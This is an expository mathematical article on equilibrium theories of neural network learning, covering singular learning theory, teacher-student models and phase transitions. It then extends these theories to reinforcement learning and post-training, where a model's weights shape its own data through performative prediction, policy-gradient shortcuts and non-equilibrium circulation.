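# Equilibrium Theories of Learning When the Model Shapes Its Own Training Data: Reinforcement Learning and Post-Training

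## What learning theory assumes about its data, and what it calls a phase transition

Equilibrium theories of learning describe a trained neural network by where training settles, without tracking how it got there. The approach comes from statistical physics, which describes a gas by its temperature and pressure rather than the path of each molecule. An equilibrium theory replaces a large network's billions of adjustable numbers (its weights, or parameters) with a few large-scale quantities, such as how well the network fits its data and how far its weights could vary without spoiling the fit. Two traditions supply most of the results. *Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded, applies algebraic geometry to Bayesian statistics. The *statistical mechanics of learning* applies methods from the physics of disordered magnets to networks that learn from other networks.

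Both traditions developed around supervised learning, in which a network fits examples collected beforehand, which it cannot alter. In reinforcement learning, the training data are the consequences of the network's own actions. Likewise, when a language model trains on its own answers, changing its weights changes its data. Whether an equilibrium description still holds in these cases depends on exactly where its derivation relies on a fixed source of data, so the derivations come first.

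### The Gibbs posterior and the free energy

Suppose that $n$ samples $x_1,\dots,x_n$ come independently from one unknown distribution $q$. A model with weights $w$ gives each sample a probability $p(x|w)$. Its *empirical loss* is the average

$$L_n(w) = \frac{-\log p(x_1|w) - \log p(x_2|w) - \dots - \log p(x_n|w)}{n},$$

and its *population loss* $L(w)$ is the same average taken over $q$ itself, which nobody can compute exactly because nobody knows $q$. Bayesian learning starts from a prior $\varphi(w)$, a spread of belief over weights before any data arrive, and reweights it:

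$$p(w|D_n) = \frac{1}{Z_n}\,e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w).$$

This is the *Gibbs posterior* for the dataset $D_n$. When the loss in the exponent is a negative log probability, the expression is ordinary Bayes' rule. It still makes sense with other losses, which later lets theorists use reward instead.

The constant $Z_n$ is the total weight over all parameter settings. Summing only over a region $U$ of weight space gives $Z_n(U)$, and the region's *free energy* is $F_n(U) = -\log Z_n(U)$. The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the probability. Probability falls exponentially with free energy, so even a difference of 5 between two regions means odds of about 150 to 1.

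A region can have low free energy because it contains a setting that fits the data very well, or because it contains a great many settings that fit tolerably. The formula that Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, reviews separates the two contributions:

$$F_n(U) = nL_n(w^*) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1).$$

Here $w^*$ is the best point in the region, $\lambda$ is its *learning coefficient*, $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity, and the last term stays bounded as $n$ grows. Most applications keep only $nL_n + \lambda\log n$. The first term grows in proportion to the amount of data and the second only with its logarithm, so with enough data a difference in accuracy always outweighs a difference in $\lambda$.

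### Why networks are "singular"

In a textbook model such as linear regression, every change of the weights changes the model's predictions, and the loss near its minimum looks like a bowl. Statisticians call such models regular. Neural networks are not regular. For example, a ReLU neuron passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise, so doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Every ReLU network has this symmetry, so it is not very informative by itself. In Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician who brought Watanabe's theory to deep learning, is more interested in how different solutions to the same task vary in the kind and amount of slack they have, meaning the ways their weights can change without affecting behaviour.

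The *local learning coefficient* (LLC), which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced as a complexity measure for networks, measures that slack. It is the exponent $\lambda$ in the rate at which low-loss volume shrinks. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the volume of weights near $w^*$ whose population loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum falls like $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, up to logarithmic factors. For a regular model, whose loss near the minimum is a bowl in $d$ dimensions, $\lambda = d/2$, half the parameter count. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives a minimal singular case, the loss $(u+v)^2$, which depends only on the sum of its two parameters. The low-loss set is a strip whose width shrinks like $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2, where a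 regular model would have 1. A direction along which the loss rises only as the fourth power adds 1/4 to $\lambda$, and a direction with no effect on the loss adds nothing. A lower LLC therefore means a simpler solution that fills more of parameter space.

The $\lambda\log n$ term follows from this picture. The factor $e^{-nL_n}$ suppresses weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than $1/n$. The remaining volume is roughly the volume at $\varepsilon = 1/n$, which is $n^{-\lambda}$, and its negative logarithm is $\lambda\log n$.

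For most trained networks, researchers have to estimate the LLC. They run a noisy form of gradient descent around the trained weights and record how far the loss rises on average. These estimates have a mixed record in cases where theory gives a value to compare them with. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) measured linear networks of rank $r$ on 100-dimensional inputs, for which $\lambda = r(200-r)/2$. The fitted curve had the right shape but was about 12 percent too low. For polynomial regression, a regular model in which $\lambda$ should be about half the degree, the estimates were too low on every range of inputs tried. Estimation is harder in large models, and LLC values for models with around a billion parameters deserve some caution. In a language model of that size, Ji and colleagues found that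 the sampler under standard settings moved each weight by several times its own magnitude and changed the model's predictions, while restricting the sampler tightly enough to prevent this made the result reflect only the prior.

### The critical sample size

Consider two regions. The first holds a simple, less accurate solution and the second a complex, more accurate one. Write $\delta L > 0$ for the loss that the second saves and $\delta\lambda > 0$ for the extra complexity it costs. To leading order the difference in free energy, first minus second, is

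$$n\,\delta L - \delta\lambda\,\log n.$$

While this is negative the simple solution holds more of the posterior. The two draw level at the *critical sample size* $n^*$, where

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta L}.$$

If $\delta\lambda = 5$ and $\delta L = 0.01$, the ratio $\delta\lambda/\delta L$ is 500 and, with natural logarithms, $n^*$ is about 4,170. The equation also has a root just above $n = 1$, which is irrelevant because the formula holds only for large $n$. At 3,500 samples the odds are about 330 to 1 for the simple solution, and at 5,000 they are about 1,660 to 1 for the accurate one. The balance of the two terms shifts smoothly, but the posterior switches from the simple solution to the accurate one within a fairly narrow range of sample sizes. If the accurate solution lowered the loss by only 0.005, $n^*$ would rise to about 9,120.

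Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested this arithmetic on a network small enough for exact theory. The network compresses six input features into two hidden dimensions and then reconstructs them. The six columns of its weight matrix, drawn as arrows in the plane, tend to form regular polygons. A pentagon, which drops one feature, has $\lambda = 7$ and loss 0.06874. A hexagon has $\lambda = 8.5$ and loss 0.04819. With a constant added for the prior, which penalises the hexagon's longer arrows, the free energies cross at $n = 601$. When Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior directly, it shifted from pentagons to hexagons between $n = 600$ and $n = 700$.

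That is a good match, but it depends on the constant, without which the same equation gives about 445. The two-term formula gives the correct direction and rough scale of a transition, but for small $n$ the terms it drops can move the crossing a long way.

### Teacher and student networks

The physics tradition instead studies how well a typical network does after a given amount of data. It assumes that one network, the teacher, labels or generates the examples, and a second network, the student, is trained to match the teacher. Since both have the same form, their similarity directly measures the student's success.

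The simplest case has a teacher and a student that each answer yes or no according to the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs. If the inputs point in every direction equally often, the two disagree with probability $\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between their weight vectors. Even if each has a million weights, the student's error rate depends only on this angle. The cosine of $\theta$ is the normalised overlap, and an overlap of 0.9 gives an error rate of about 14 percent. The overlap is an *order parameter*, a number that summarises the state of a large system, as magnetisation does for the atoms of a magnet.

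Networks with hidden layers need a few more overlaps. *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network* (2020) uses three sets for the first layer: $Q$ between the student's hidden units, $R$ between student and teacher units, and $T$ between the teacher's. $Q$ and $R$ change as the student learns, while $T$ stays constant because the teacher does not learn.

To find the equilibrium values, physicists put a Gibbs distribution over the student's weights, much like the posterior above, and compute its free energy averaged over training sets drawn from the teacher. *A statistical physics approach to learning curves for the Inverse Ising problem* (2017) describes this approach for a student that has to recover the couplings of a model magnet. Averaging the logarithm of a sum over random datasets is difficult, so physicists usually use the *replica method*, which considers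 many copies of the student given the same data. They call the data *quenched disorder*, after the impurities frozen into a metal. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) states that the teacher and its dataset "are kept fixed during learning". The method has since been extended to students that learn from rewards, but this required changing that fixed setup.

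### Where the derivations need a fixed distribution

The free energy formula first needs it for a central limit theorem. Write $K(w)$ for the excess of the population loss over its minimum and $K_n(w)$ for the same excess on the actual samples. In Watanabe's proof

$$nK_n(w) = nK(w) - \sqrt{nK(w)}\;\xi_n(w),$$

where $\xi_n$ collects the sampling noise as a sum of $n$ independent terms with mean zero and the same distribution. As $n$ grows this sum becomes a Gaussian process, and that keeps the remainder in the formula bounded. (At the minimum the definition of $\xi_n$ reads 0/0. Watanabe removes the difficulty with Hironaka's resolution theorem, a change of coordinates that turns the excess loss near any singularity into a product of powers, from which $\lambda$ can be read off.) If later samples follow a different law from earlier ones, the terms no longer match and this version of the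 theorem does not apply. Other versions allow independent terms with different distributions. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, use one of these, due to Lyapounov, to carry the formula over to reinforcement learning. Independence is a separate requirement, and relaxing identical sampling does nothing to relax it.

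The formula also needs a fixed loss function. The loss $L(w)$ depends on $q$, and so do the best point $w^*$, its loss and its LLC. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use this dependence by reweighting the training data to raise the LLC of a solution they do not want. The derivation of $n^*$ compares two regions on the same samples. If the network's own weights shift $q$, the LLC of a solution depends on which network produced the data, and the two regions are no longer scored on the same samples.

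In the teacher–student method, the assumption enters through the average over datasets. The probability of a training set depends only on the teacher, so the theorist can average over datasets while leaving the student's weights as free variables. The definitions of the order parameters also rely on the assumption. For example, the overlap $Q$ between two hidden units contains the covariance matrix of the inputs. If that matrix changed with the student, $Q$ and $R$ might not be enough to describe the system.

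A theory can give up equilibrium and still assume that the training data come from a single distribution. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues for a "learning mechanics" that follows training through time, but lists a dataset sampled from a single unknown distribution among the basic ingredients.

### Four meanings of "phase transition"

In physics, a phase transition is a singularity, a point where the free energy stops being a smooth function of temperature or some other variable. This happens only in an infinitely large system. Finite systems change smoothly, so a steep curve measured at one size may be only a *smooth crossover*, which stays rounded however large the system becomes. To check, physicists usually repeat the measurement at several sizes and see whether the change sharpens around a common point.

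Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, did this for *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples early and begins to answer new ones correctly only much later. They trained one small transformer design on addition modulo a prime $p$ and took $p$ as the size of the system. The order parameter was the contrast between the five strongest directions in the network's internal activity and the rest. With 13 primes, 10 training fractions and 50 random seeds for each combination, the change sharpened as $p$ grew, and the curves for different sizes crossed when the training set held about 39 percent of all possible sums. The peak of the variation between seeds kept growing with $p$, with no sign of levelling off. On a second, denser grid with primes up to 397, a power law fitted this growth better than a saturating curve by 16.8 points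 on the Akaike criterion, a wide margin. The work is unusually careful for the field, but it leaves gaps. On the second grid the curves crossed at 41.8 percent, the saturating curve was only one of many possible crossovers, and whether the transition is continuous or a discontinuous jump remains unresolved.

A *Bayesian phase transition* is a jump of the Gibbs posterior from one region of weight space to another as the number of samples $n$ grows, such as the jump from the pentagon to the hexagon. It happens at a finite $n$. Because the change is in a probability distribution over weights, a single training run need not go through it.

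In a *dynamical transition*, the loss plotted against training time stays on one plateau, then drops quickly to another. Chen and colleagues trained their toy network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on small batches of data. The plateaus were at the loss values of known polygons, and each drop in loss came with a jump in the estimated LLC, a pattern they named "opposing staircases". The dataset had 1,000 samples throughout training. They started the runs near a high-loss four-sided solution to make transitions easier to catch, so the experiment provides little evidence about how common such transitions are.

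The last meaning is a *threshold in a control parameter*. An experimenter varies a setting, such as the noise in the labels or the strength of a penalty, and compares the finished runs. In Watanabe's Bayesian example from mixture models, changing one number in the prior moves the posterior onto a different set of solutions. The grokking study varies the training fraction, and also tests whether the threshold would be a singularity in an infinite system. Most reports of thresholds in machine learning come from one model size, which is not enough to determine this.

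### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Free energy describes the posterior, whereas engineers train networks with SGD or a related method. To connect the two, Chen and colleagues proposed that the dynamical transitions in neural network training have Bayesian antecedents. If a run moves from one plateau to another, the posterior should move between the same two regions at some sample size.

A transition in the posterior need not occur in training, because a high barrier can stop SGD from making it. Chen and colleagues never saw the pentagon turn into the hexagon during training, although the posterior makes that transition. Results from the toy model mostly supported the claim that transitions in training have antecedents in the posterior. Free energy curves pointed to an antecedent for six of the eight kinds of dynamical transition they recorded. For the other two, the crossing would fall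 at so few samples that the analysis was inconclusive.

The link between Bayesian learning and SGD remains unproven. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the theory as applying exactly to Bayesian learning but "not directly" to SGD. Wang and Murfet call the link a hypothesis rather than a theorem, and in November 2026 Elliott and colleagues still listed it as an open challenge. In principle, adding the right amount of random noise to gradient descent makes it sample from the posterior. But according to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), this takes unrealistically long, and the claim that ordinary training samples from the posterior is "likely false for real-world neural networks".

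Weaker versions have more support. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) models late training as diffusion through a porous material and derives a steady state close to a tempered posterior (one with a rescaled loss), corrected for which regions SGD can reach. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) studies how a transformer learns to copy earlier tokens. It finds that Bayesian theory agrees with networks trained by the Adam optimiser, after excluding runs that got stuck in poor minima. That exclusion matters because getting stuck is the main way training can depart from the posterior.

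Grokking is an awkward case. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) describes it as a move from a memorising solution with a high LLC to a general one with a low LLC. Both fit the training data almost perfectly, and the dataset never changes. The leading terms therefore favour the general solution at every $n$, so there is no crossing for the switch during training to correspond to, unless the dropped terms reverse the order when data are scarce. Something like this may well happen, since Bi and colleagues' threshold in the training fraction is in effect a threshold in the number of examples. But Cullen and colleagues deliberately separate sample size from training time, using the LLC to rank the solutions and attributing the timing of the switch to the optimiser.

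Free energy also explains little so far about the timing of transitions. Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks on modular addition and checked whether the change in free energy accounted for the grokking delay in the 168 that grokked. The slope had the expected sign, but the fit was poor. In the polygon model, even the sign depended on the method used to identify transitions. The idea comes from chemistry, where reaction rates depend on the height of the barrier between two states, but nobody yet has a principled way to measure the corresponding barrier in a network.

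Predictions from the hypothesis have often been correct in small systems. A staircase-shaped training curve is consistent with a Bayesian transition but does not establish that one occurred.

### Terms from reinforcement learning and post-training

A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation; here it is a network with weights $w$. Running the policy in its environment produces a *trajectory* $\tau$, the sequence of situations, observations and actions in one episode. The *return* $r(\tau)$ is the trajectory's total reward, usually with later rewards discounted, and the expected return $R(w)$ is its average over the trajectories that the policy generates. The *regret* $G(w) = R_{\max} - R(w)$ is the shortfall from the best achievable expected return, and is used here as the loss is in supervised learning.

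*REINFORCE* is the basic training algorithm. It samples trajectories from the current policy and makes each action more or less likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. In symbols, the gradient is

$$\nabla_w R(w) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q_w}\Big[\sum_t r(\tau_{\ge t})\,\nabla_w\log\pi_w(a_t|o_{t-1})\Big],$$

where $\pi_w(a_t|o_{t-1})$ is the probability of the action taken given the latest observation, and $r(\tau_{\ge t})$ is the return from step $t$ onward. The subscript on $q_w$ marks the break with everything above: the distribution of the data now carries the weights.

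Data are *on-policy* if the policy being trained generated them and *off-policy* if another policy did, often an older copy of the same network. The policy that produced a trajectory is its *behaviour policy*. To learn from off-policy data without bias, an algorithm multiplies each trajectory's contribution by an *importance weight*, which is the trajectory's probability under the candidate policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy.

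For a language model, the policy is the model, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and a trajectory is a complete answer or a long series of steps using tools. Developers first *pretrain* the model to predict a very large body of text. All later training is *post-training*, and the number and order of its stages differ between developers.

- *Supervised fine-tuning* continues the same kind of training on worked examples of good answers.
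- In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains to score well with it. A penalty of strength $\beta$ usually holds the model near its starting point. The ideal solution of that trade-off is a *Gibbs policy*, which weights each output by its reference probability times $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$. It is a distribution over outputs, unlike the Gibbs posterior, which is a distribution over weights.
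- In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) a program checks each answer, for instance by running code against tests, and gives the reward.

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use a dataset that exists before the run begins, even if an earlier model wrote part of it. The two reinforcement stages usually generate their data during the run, using the model being trained.

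## Two kinds of feedback from model to data

A reinforcement-learning agent and a credit model that its bank retrains every month both learn from data they helped to produce. For an equilibrium theory, the two cases differ greatly because of a single term in a derivative. The agent's average update follows the slope of one fixed function of its weights, while the credit model's update may not follow the slope of any function.

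### The derivative in two parts

Write $\theta$ for the weights, as most work on this subject does, and $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results when a model with those weights is in use. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the loss on a data point $z$, the average loss is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

The weights appear twice. Changing them changes the loss on any given data point, and it also changes which data points turn up. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, separate the two effects with the product rule. If $p_\theta(z)$ is the probability of $z$ under $\mathcal D(\theta)$, then

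$$\nabla J(\theta)=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z;\theta)\big]}_{\text{fixed-data term}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\ell(z;\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z)\big]}_{\text{data-shift term}}.$$

In ordinary supervised learning, the data-shift term is zero. In reinforcement learning, a data point is a trajectory and its loss is minus its return, which does not depend on the weights once the trajectory is given. The fixed-data term is therefore zero, and the whole policy gradient is a data-shift term, which REINFORCE estimates. A trajectory's probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of the environment's responses. Only the action probabilities depend on $\theta$, so the algorithm can compute $\nabla\log p_\theta$ without knowing how the environment works. Even as the trajectories change during training, the average update remains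 the gradient of the same function, the expected return.

The data-shift term is harder for a bank to compute, because the bank would have to know how borrowers respond to small changes in its model. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) describe a lender that predicts a high risk of default, charges a higher interest rate because of it, and so makes default more likely. Izzo and colleagues estimate such responses by comparing earlier versions of the model with the data each one produced, but their method needs a known family of distributions and at least as many earlier versions as the model has parameters. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) describes a newer method that deploys slightly perturbed copies of the model instead. Neither method looks feasible for a network with billions of weights.

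So in practice people retrain on the data at hand, which means following only the fixed-data term. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) calls improvement from fitting current data "learning" and improvement from moving the data "steering". Retraining also steers, since every new model shifts the data, but the update doesn't account for that shift.

### Testing whether an update is a gradient

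A *potential* is a function whose downhill direction gives the average update everywhere. If a smooth potential exists, its mixed second derivatives agree, so the rate at which the first component of the update changes with $\theta_2$ must equal the rate at which the second component changes with $\theta_1$. For retraining, these rates contain a term $\mathbb E[\partial_i\ell\;\partial_j\log p_\theta]$, which generally changes when $i$ and $j$ are swapped. With a single parameter, there are no mixed derivatives to compare, and a potential always exists.

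Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, applied the test to a common shortcut in reinforcement learning. When each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by $\gamma$, the exact gradient discounts the rewards that follow each action, and also discounts the action's whole contribution by how late in the episode it comes. Many implementations leave out the second discount. They checked the eight algorithms in a popular software library and found that only one of the associated papers acknowledged the omission.

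Their counterexample has two decisions. The agent must choose correctly at the first to reach the second, and choosing correctly there earns a reward of 1. If the probabilities of the correct choices are $\sigma(\theta_1)$ and $\sigma(\theta_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, the shortcut gives the update

$$F=\big(\gamma\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2),\;\;\sigma(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2)\big).$$

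The two cross-derivatives are $\gamma\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\sigma'(\theta_2)$ and $\sigma'(\theta_1)\sigma'(\theta_2)$. They differ whenever $\gamma<1$, so $F$ is not the gradient of anything.

This does no harm by itself. For $\gamma>0$ the update here is the exact gradient with its second component divided by $\gamma$, so small steps still raise the discounted return. A second example from the same paper is more worrying, for a different reason. One parameter controls the choice in every state, and the agent picks a certain action with probability $p$. With $\gamma=0$, the first state contributes $2p(1-p)$ to the average update and the second contributes $-4p(1-p)$. The sum is negative, so training drives $p$ to zero. The resulting policy is the worst possible for both the discounted return ($-1$, when $+1$ was available) and the undiscounted return ($-99$, when $+99$ was available). Since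 there is only one parameter, this update does have a potential, and training minimises the fixed function $2p$, which is smallest at the worst policy.

The shortcut equals the exact gradient when $\gamma=1$, so *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the shortcut as a biased approximation to the undiscounted gradient. Post-training that scores whole answers without discounting avoids the problem.

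### Stable and optimal models

Where does retraining end up, if it settles at all? Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of solution. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that it brings about:

$$\theta_{\rm PS}\in\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_{\rm PS})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data which that other model would bring about:

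$$\theta_{\rm PO}\in\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

At a stable point that is not on a boundary, the fixed-data term is zero, so retraining returns the same model. At an optimum, the two terms cancel.

Their example is a biased coin. A feature $X$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and the coin lands heads with probability $\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$. The model estimates the probability of heads as $\tfrac12+\theta X$, and its loss is the squared error. $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the prediction influences the coin.

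If the model in use has parameter $\theta$, the best fit to its data is $\mu+\varepsilon\theta$. Setting this equal to $\theta$ gives the stable point $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$. The optimum minimizes the average loss when the data changes with $\theta$. That loss is $\tfrac14-2\mu\theta+(1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2$, which is lowest at $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

With $\mu=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, the stable point is 0.133 and the optimum is 0.2. Retraining from zero gives 0.1, then 0.125, then 0.131, approaching 0.133. At the stable point, when $X=1$, the model gives heads a probability of 63.3 percent, which matches how often the coin lands heads. The optimal model gives heads a probability of 70 percent, but the coin lands heads only 65 percent of the time. The optimal model is miscalibrated by five points, but overpredicting heads makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.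 The loss falls only slightly, from 0.2322 to 0.2300. Retraining from the optimum moves the model to 0.15 in the first round.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model produces never provide evidence against it. Current data are enough to check whether a model is stable, but not whether it is optimal, which also requires data that would exist only if a different model were in use.

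### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence under three assumptions.

- *Sensitivity* $\varepsilon$: moving the weights by a distance $d$ moves the data distribution by at most $\varepsilon d$. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one must carry probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- *Smoothness* $s$: the gradient of the loss changes by at most $s$ for each unit by which a data point or the weights move.
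- *Strong convexity* $c$: on every data point, the loss curves upward in every direction at least as steeply as a parabola with second derivative $c$.

If $\varepsilon<c/s$, retraining to the exact minimum in each round converges to a unique stable point. (The original writes $\beta$ for $s$ and $\gamma$ for $c$.) If two models differ by a distance $d$, their data differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so the gradients on those data differ by at most $s\varepsilon d$. Because the loss has curvature at least $c$, the two minima are then at most $s\varepsilon d/c$ apart. The condition makes $s\varepsilon/c$ less than 1, so each round of retraining brings the models closer together. In the coin example, each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by $\varepsilon = 1/4$.

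Dropping any of the assumptions can prevent convergence. For example, suppose the loss is proportional to $y\theta$, with $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1, and the outcome is $y=\varepsilon\theta$. The loss is linear in $\theta$, so the best response is $-1$ when $y$ is positive and 1 when $y$ is negative. Retraining therefore alternates between $-1$ and 1 forever, however weak the feedback.

Strong convexity also keeps the stable point within $2L\varepsilon/c$ of the optimum, where $L$ bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. Without strong convexity, this bound no longer applies. Izzo and colleagues give an example with a linear loss $z\theta$ and data of mean $a_1\theta+a_0$, in which the stable point is twice the optimum. When $a_1$ is positive, the average loss at the stable point is zero, which is no better than at $\theta=0$.

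The convexity assumption is a serious obstacle for neural networks. The singular models of the previous section have directions in weight space along which the loss does not change, so for them $c=0$ and no positive sensitivity satisfies the condition. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that Mofakhami and colleagues relax the assumption by measuring sensitivity as how much the data change when the model's *predictions* change. This approach requires weaker assumptions about the loss as a function of the weights, but stronger ones about the distribution map.

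In the convergent case, equilibrium theory can describe training as descent on a fixed function $F(\theta)$, the loss on the stable model's data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, following Drusvyatskiy and Xiao, show that when $\varepsilon<c/s$ the gradient on current data makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the gradient of $F$. Small gradient steps therefore reduce $F$, and the difference between the two gradients vanishes as training approaches the stable point.

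Equilibrium theory with $F$ can still be inaccurate near the stable point, because the gradient also vanishes there, at the same rate as the error, so the relative error need not shrink. In the coin example, $F$ has curvature 2, while retraining pulls the weights towards the stable point with strength $2(1-\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=0.25$ and uniform noise, the variance of the weights would be a third larger than the value calculated from $F$.

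### Stability for any distribution map

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove a result that needs no assumption about how the data respond to the model. It concerns *regret* in the online learning sense, not the regret $G(w)$ defined earlier. In each of $N$ rounds, an algorithm picks a model and then sees data. Its online regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model, chosen in hindsight for the same data. If online regret grows more slowly than $N$, the average regret per round goes to zero.

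They prove that the uniform mixture of the $N$ models is then performatively stable, up to an error of the online regret divided by $N$. This holds because the usual guarantees for online algorithms apply even if an opponent chooses the data after seeing the model, and a population that reacts to the model is a special case of such an opponent. The remaining term is the difference between the sampled losses and their averages, which is zero in expectation.

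This stability applies to the $N$ models as a group. If we draw one of them at random for each use and pool the resulting data, no single fixed model would have a lower average loss on the pool. But any one of the models, including the last, may be far from stable on its own data.

An example from Perdomo and colleagues illustrates the difference. The outcome is 0 if the model predicts a half or more, and 1 if it predicts less. No single model is stable, and retraining on only the latest outcome makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1. Farina and Perdomo point out that retraining on all past outcomes brings the predictions ever closer to a half, and the mixture of these models is nearly stable. The mixture is also nearly optimal in this example, but stability does not guarantee this, since stable solutions have the highest possible average loss in some known cases.

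Randomising also avoids a computational problem. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 result by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard once $\varepsilon s/c$ exceeds 1, so there is probably no efficient way to find one.

The distribution map can be arbitrary, but the algorithms with worked-out guarantees require a convex loss. Their error falls like $1/\sqrt N$, or like $(\log N)/N$ if the loss is strongly convex. Deep networks do not have convex losses. To use the theorem, a developer would also have to serve each user a checkpoint drawn at random from the whole training run, and no one releases language models that way.

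### Potential, detailed balance and circulating flow

Real training is noisy, so the weights keep moving even after training converges. If the average update points downhill on a potential $V$, and the noise has the same strength $T$ in every direction and at every point, the weights settle into a steady distribution proportional to $e^{-V/T}$, which has the same form as the Gibbs posterior. Such a system has *detailed balance*, meaning that in the steady state every transition is as frequent as its reverse, so there is no net flow. Without a potential, there can still be a steady distribution, but probability may circulate within it.

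Two parameters are enough to show this. Let the loss be $\tfrac12\lVert z-\theta\rVert^2$, so that the model tries to match the mean of its data, and let that mean be $A\theta$ with

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&-\omega\\ \omega&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix is antisymmetric. It turns every vector by a quarter turn and multiplies its length by $\omega$, so the data always lie off to one side of the model. Small gradient steps on current data, plus noise, give

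$$d\theta=(A\theta-\theta)\,dt+\sqrt{2T}\,dW,$$

where $dW$ is random noise with independent components. Without feedback ($\omega=0$), the term $-\theta$ pulls the weights towards the origin and they settle into a round Gaussian with variance $T$ in each direction. Feedback adds the velocity $A\theta$, which is always at right angles to $\theta$. It carries probability around circles centred on the origin, and the Gaussian has the same density all the way round each circle. So the steady distribution does not change at all. The flow does. At every point other than the origin there is now a net current $A\theta\,p(\theta)$, where $p$ is the density, and the whole distribution turns anticlockwise. The mixed-derivative test agrees that no potential exists, since the cross-derivatives of the average update are $-\omega$ and $\omega$.

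Physicists know this system well. *Dynamical large deviations of diffusions* (2022) calls it transverse diffusion, and *Thermodynamic Concentration Inequalities* (2026) uses it because the rotation can vary while the density stays the same. Although this unchanged density is a special feature, circulation is common. According to *Characterising the nonequilibrium stationary states of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes* (2018), a linear noisy system with several variables generically violates detailed balance, whereas the one-variable version always satisfies it.

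A snapshot of the weights therefore cannot show whether the system is in equilibrium. A researcher who trained a thousand of these models and looked only at the final weights would find the same Gaussian for every $\omega$. Successive checkpoints from one run would reveal the difference, because the line from the origin to $\theta$ sweeps out area at an average rate of $\omega T$, which is zero in equilibrium. *A Theoretical Review of Area Production Rates as Test Statistics* (2024) studies tests of this kind.

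The rotation comes from leaving out the data-shift term, not from feedback itself. If the data move with the model, the average loss is $\tfrac12(1+\omega^2)\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ plus a constant, and following its full gradient leads to the origin without circulation. Retraining doesn't always produce circulation either. If we replace $A\theta$ with $a\theta$, where $a<1$, the data lie in the same direction as the model. Retraining then has the potential $\tfrac12(1-a)\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, and feedback only changes the width of the Gaussian. Most real feedback presumably causes some circulation and also changes the width.

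The example also shows that the convergence condition is a worst-case one. Here the sensitivity is $\omega$ and $s=c=1$. Retraining to the exact minimum sends $\theta$ to $A\theta$ in each round, so $\theta$ spirals inward for $\omega<1$ and outward for $\omega>1$. Gradient steps without noise converge for every $\omega$ if the step size is below $2/(1+\omega^2)$.

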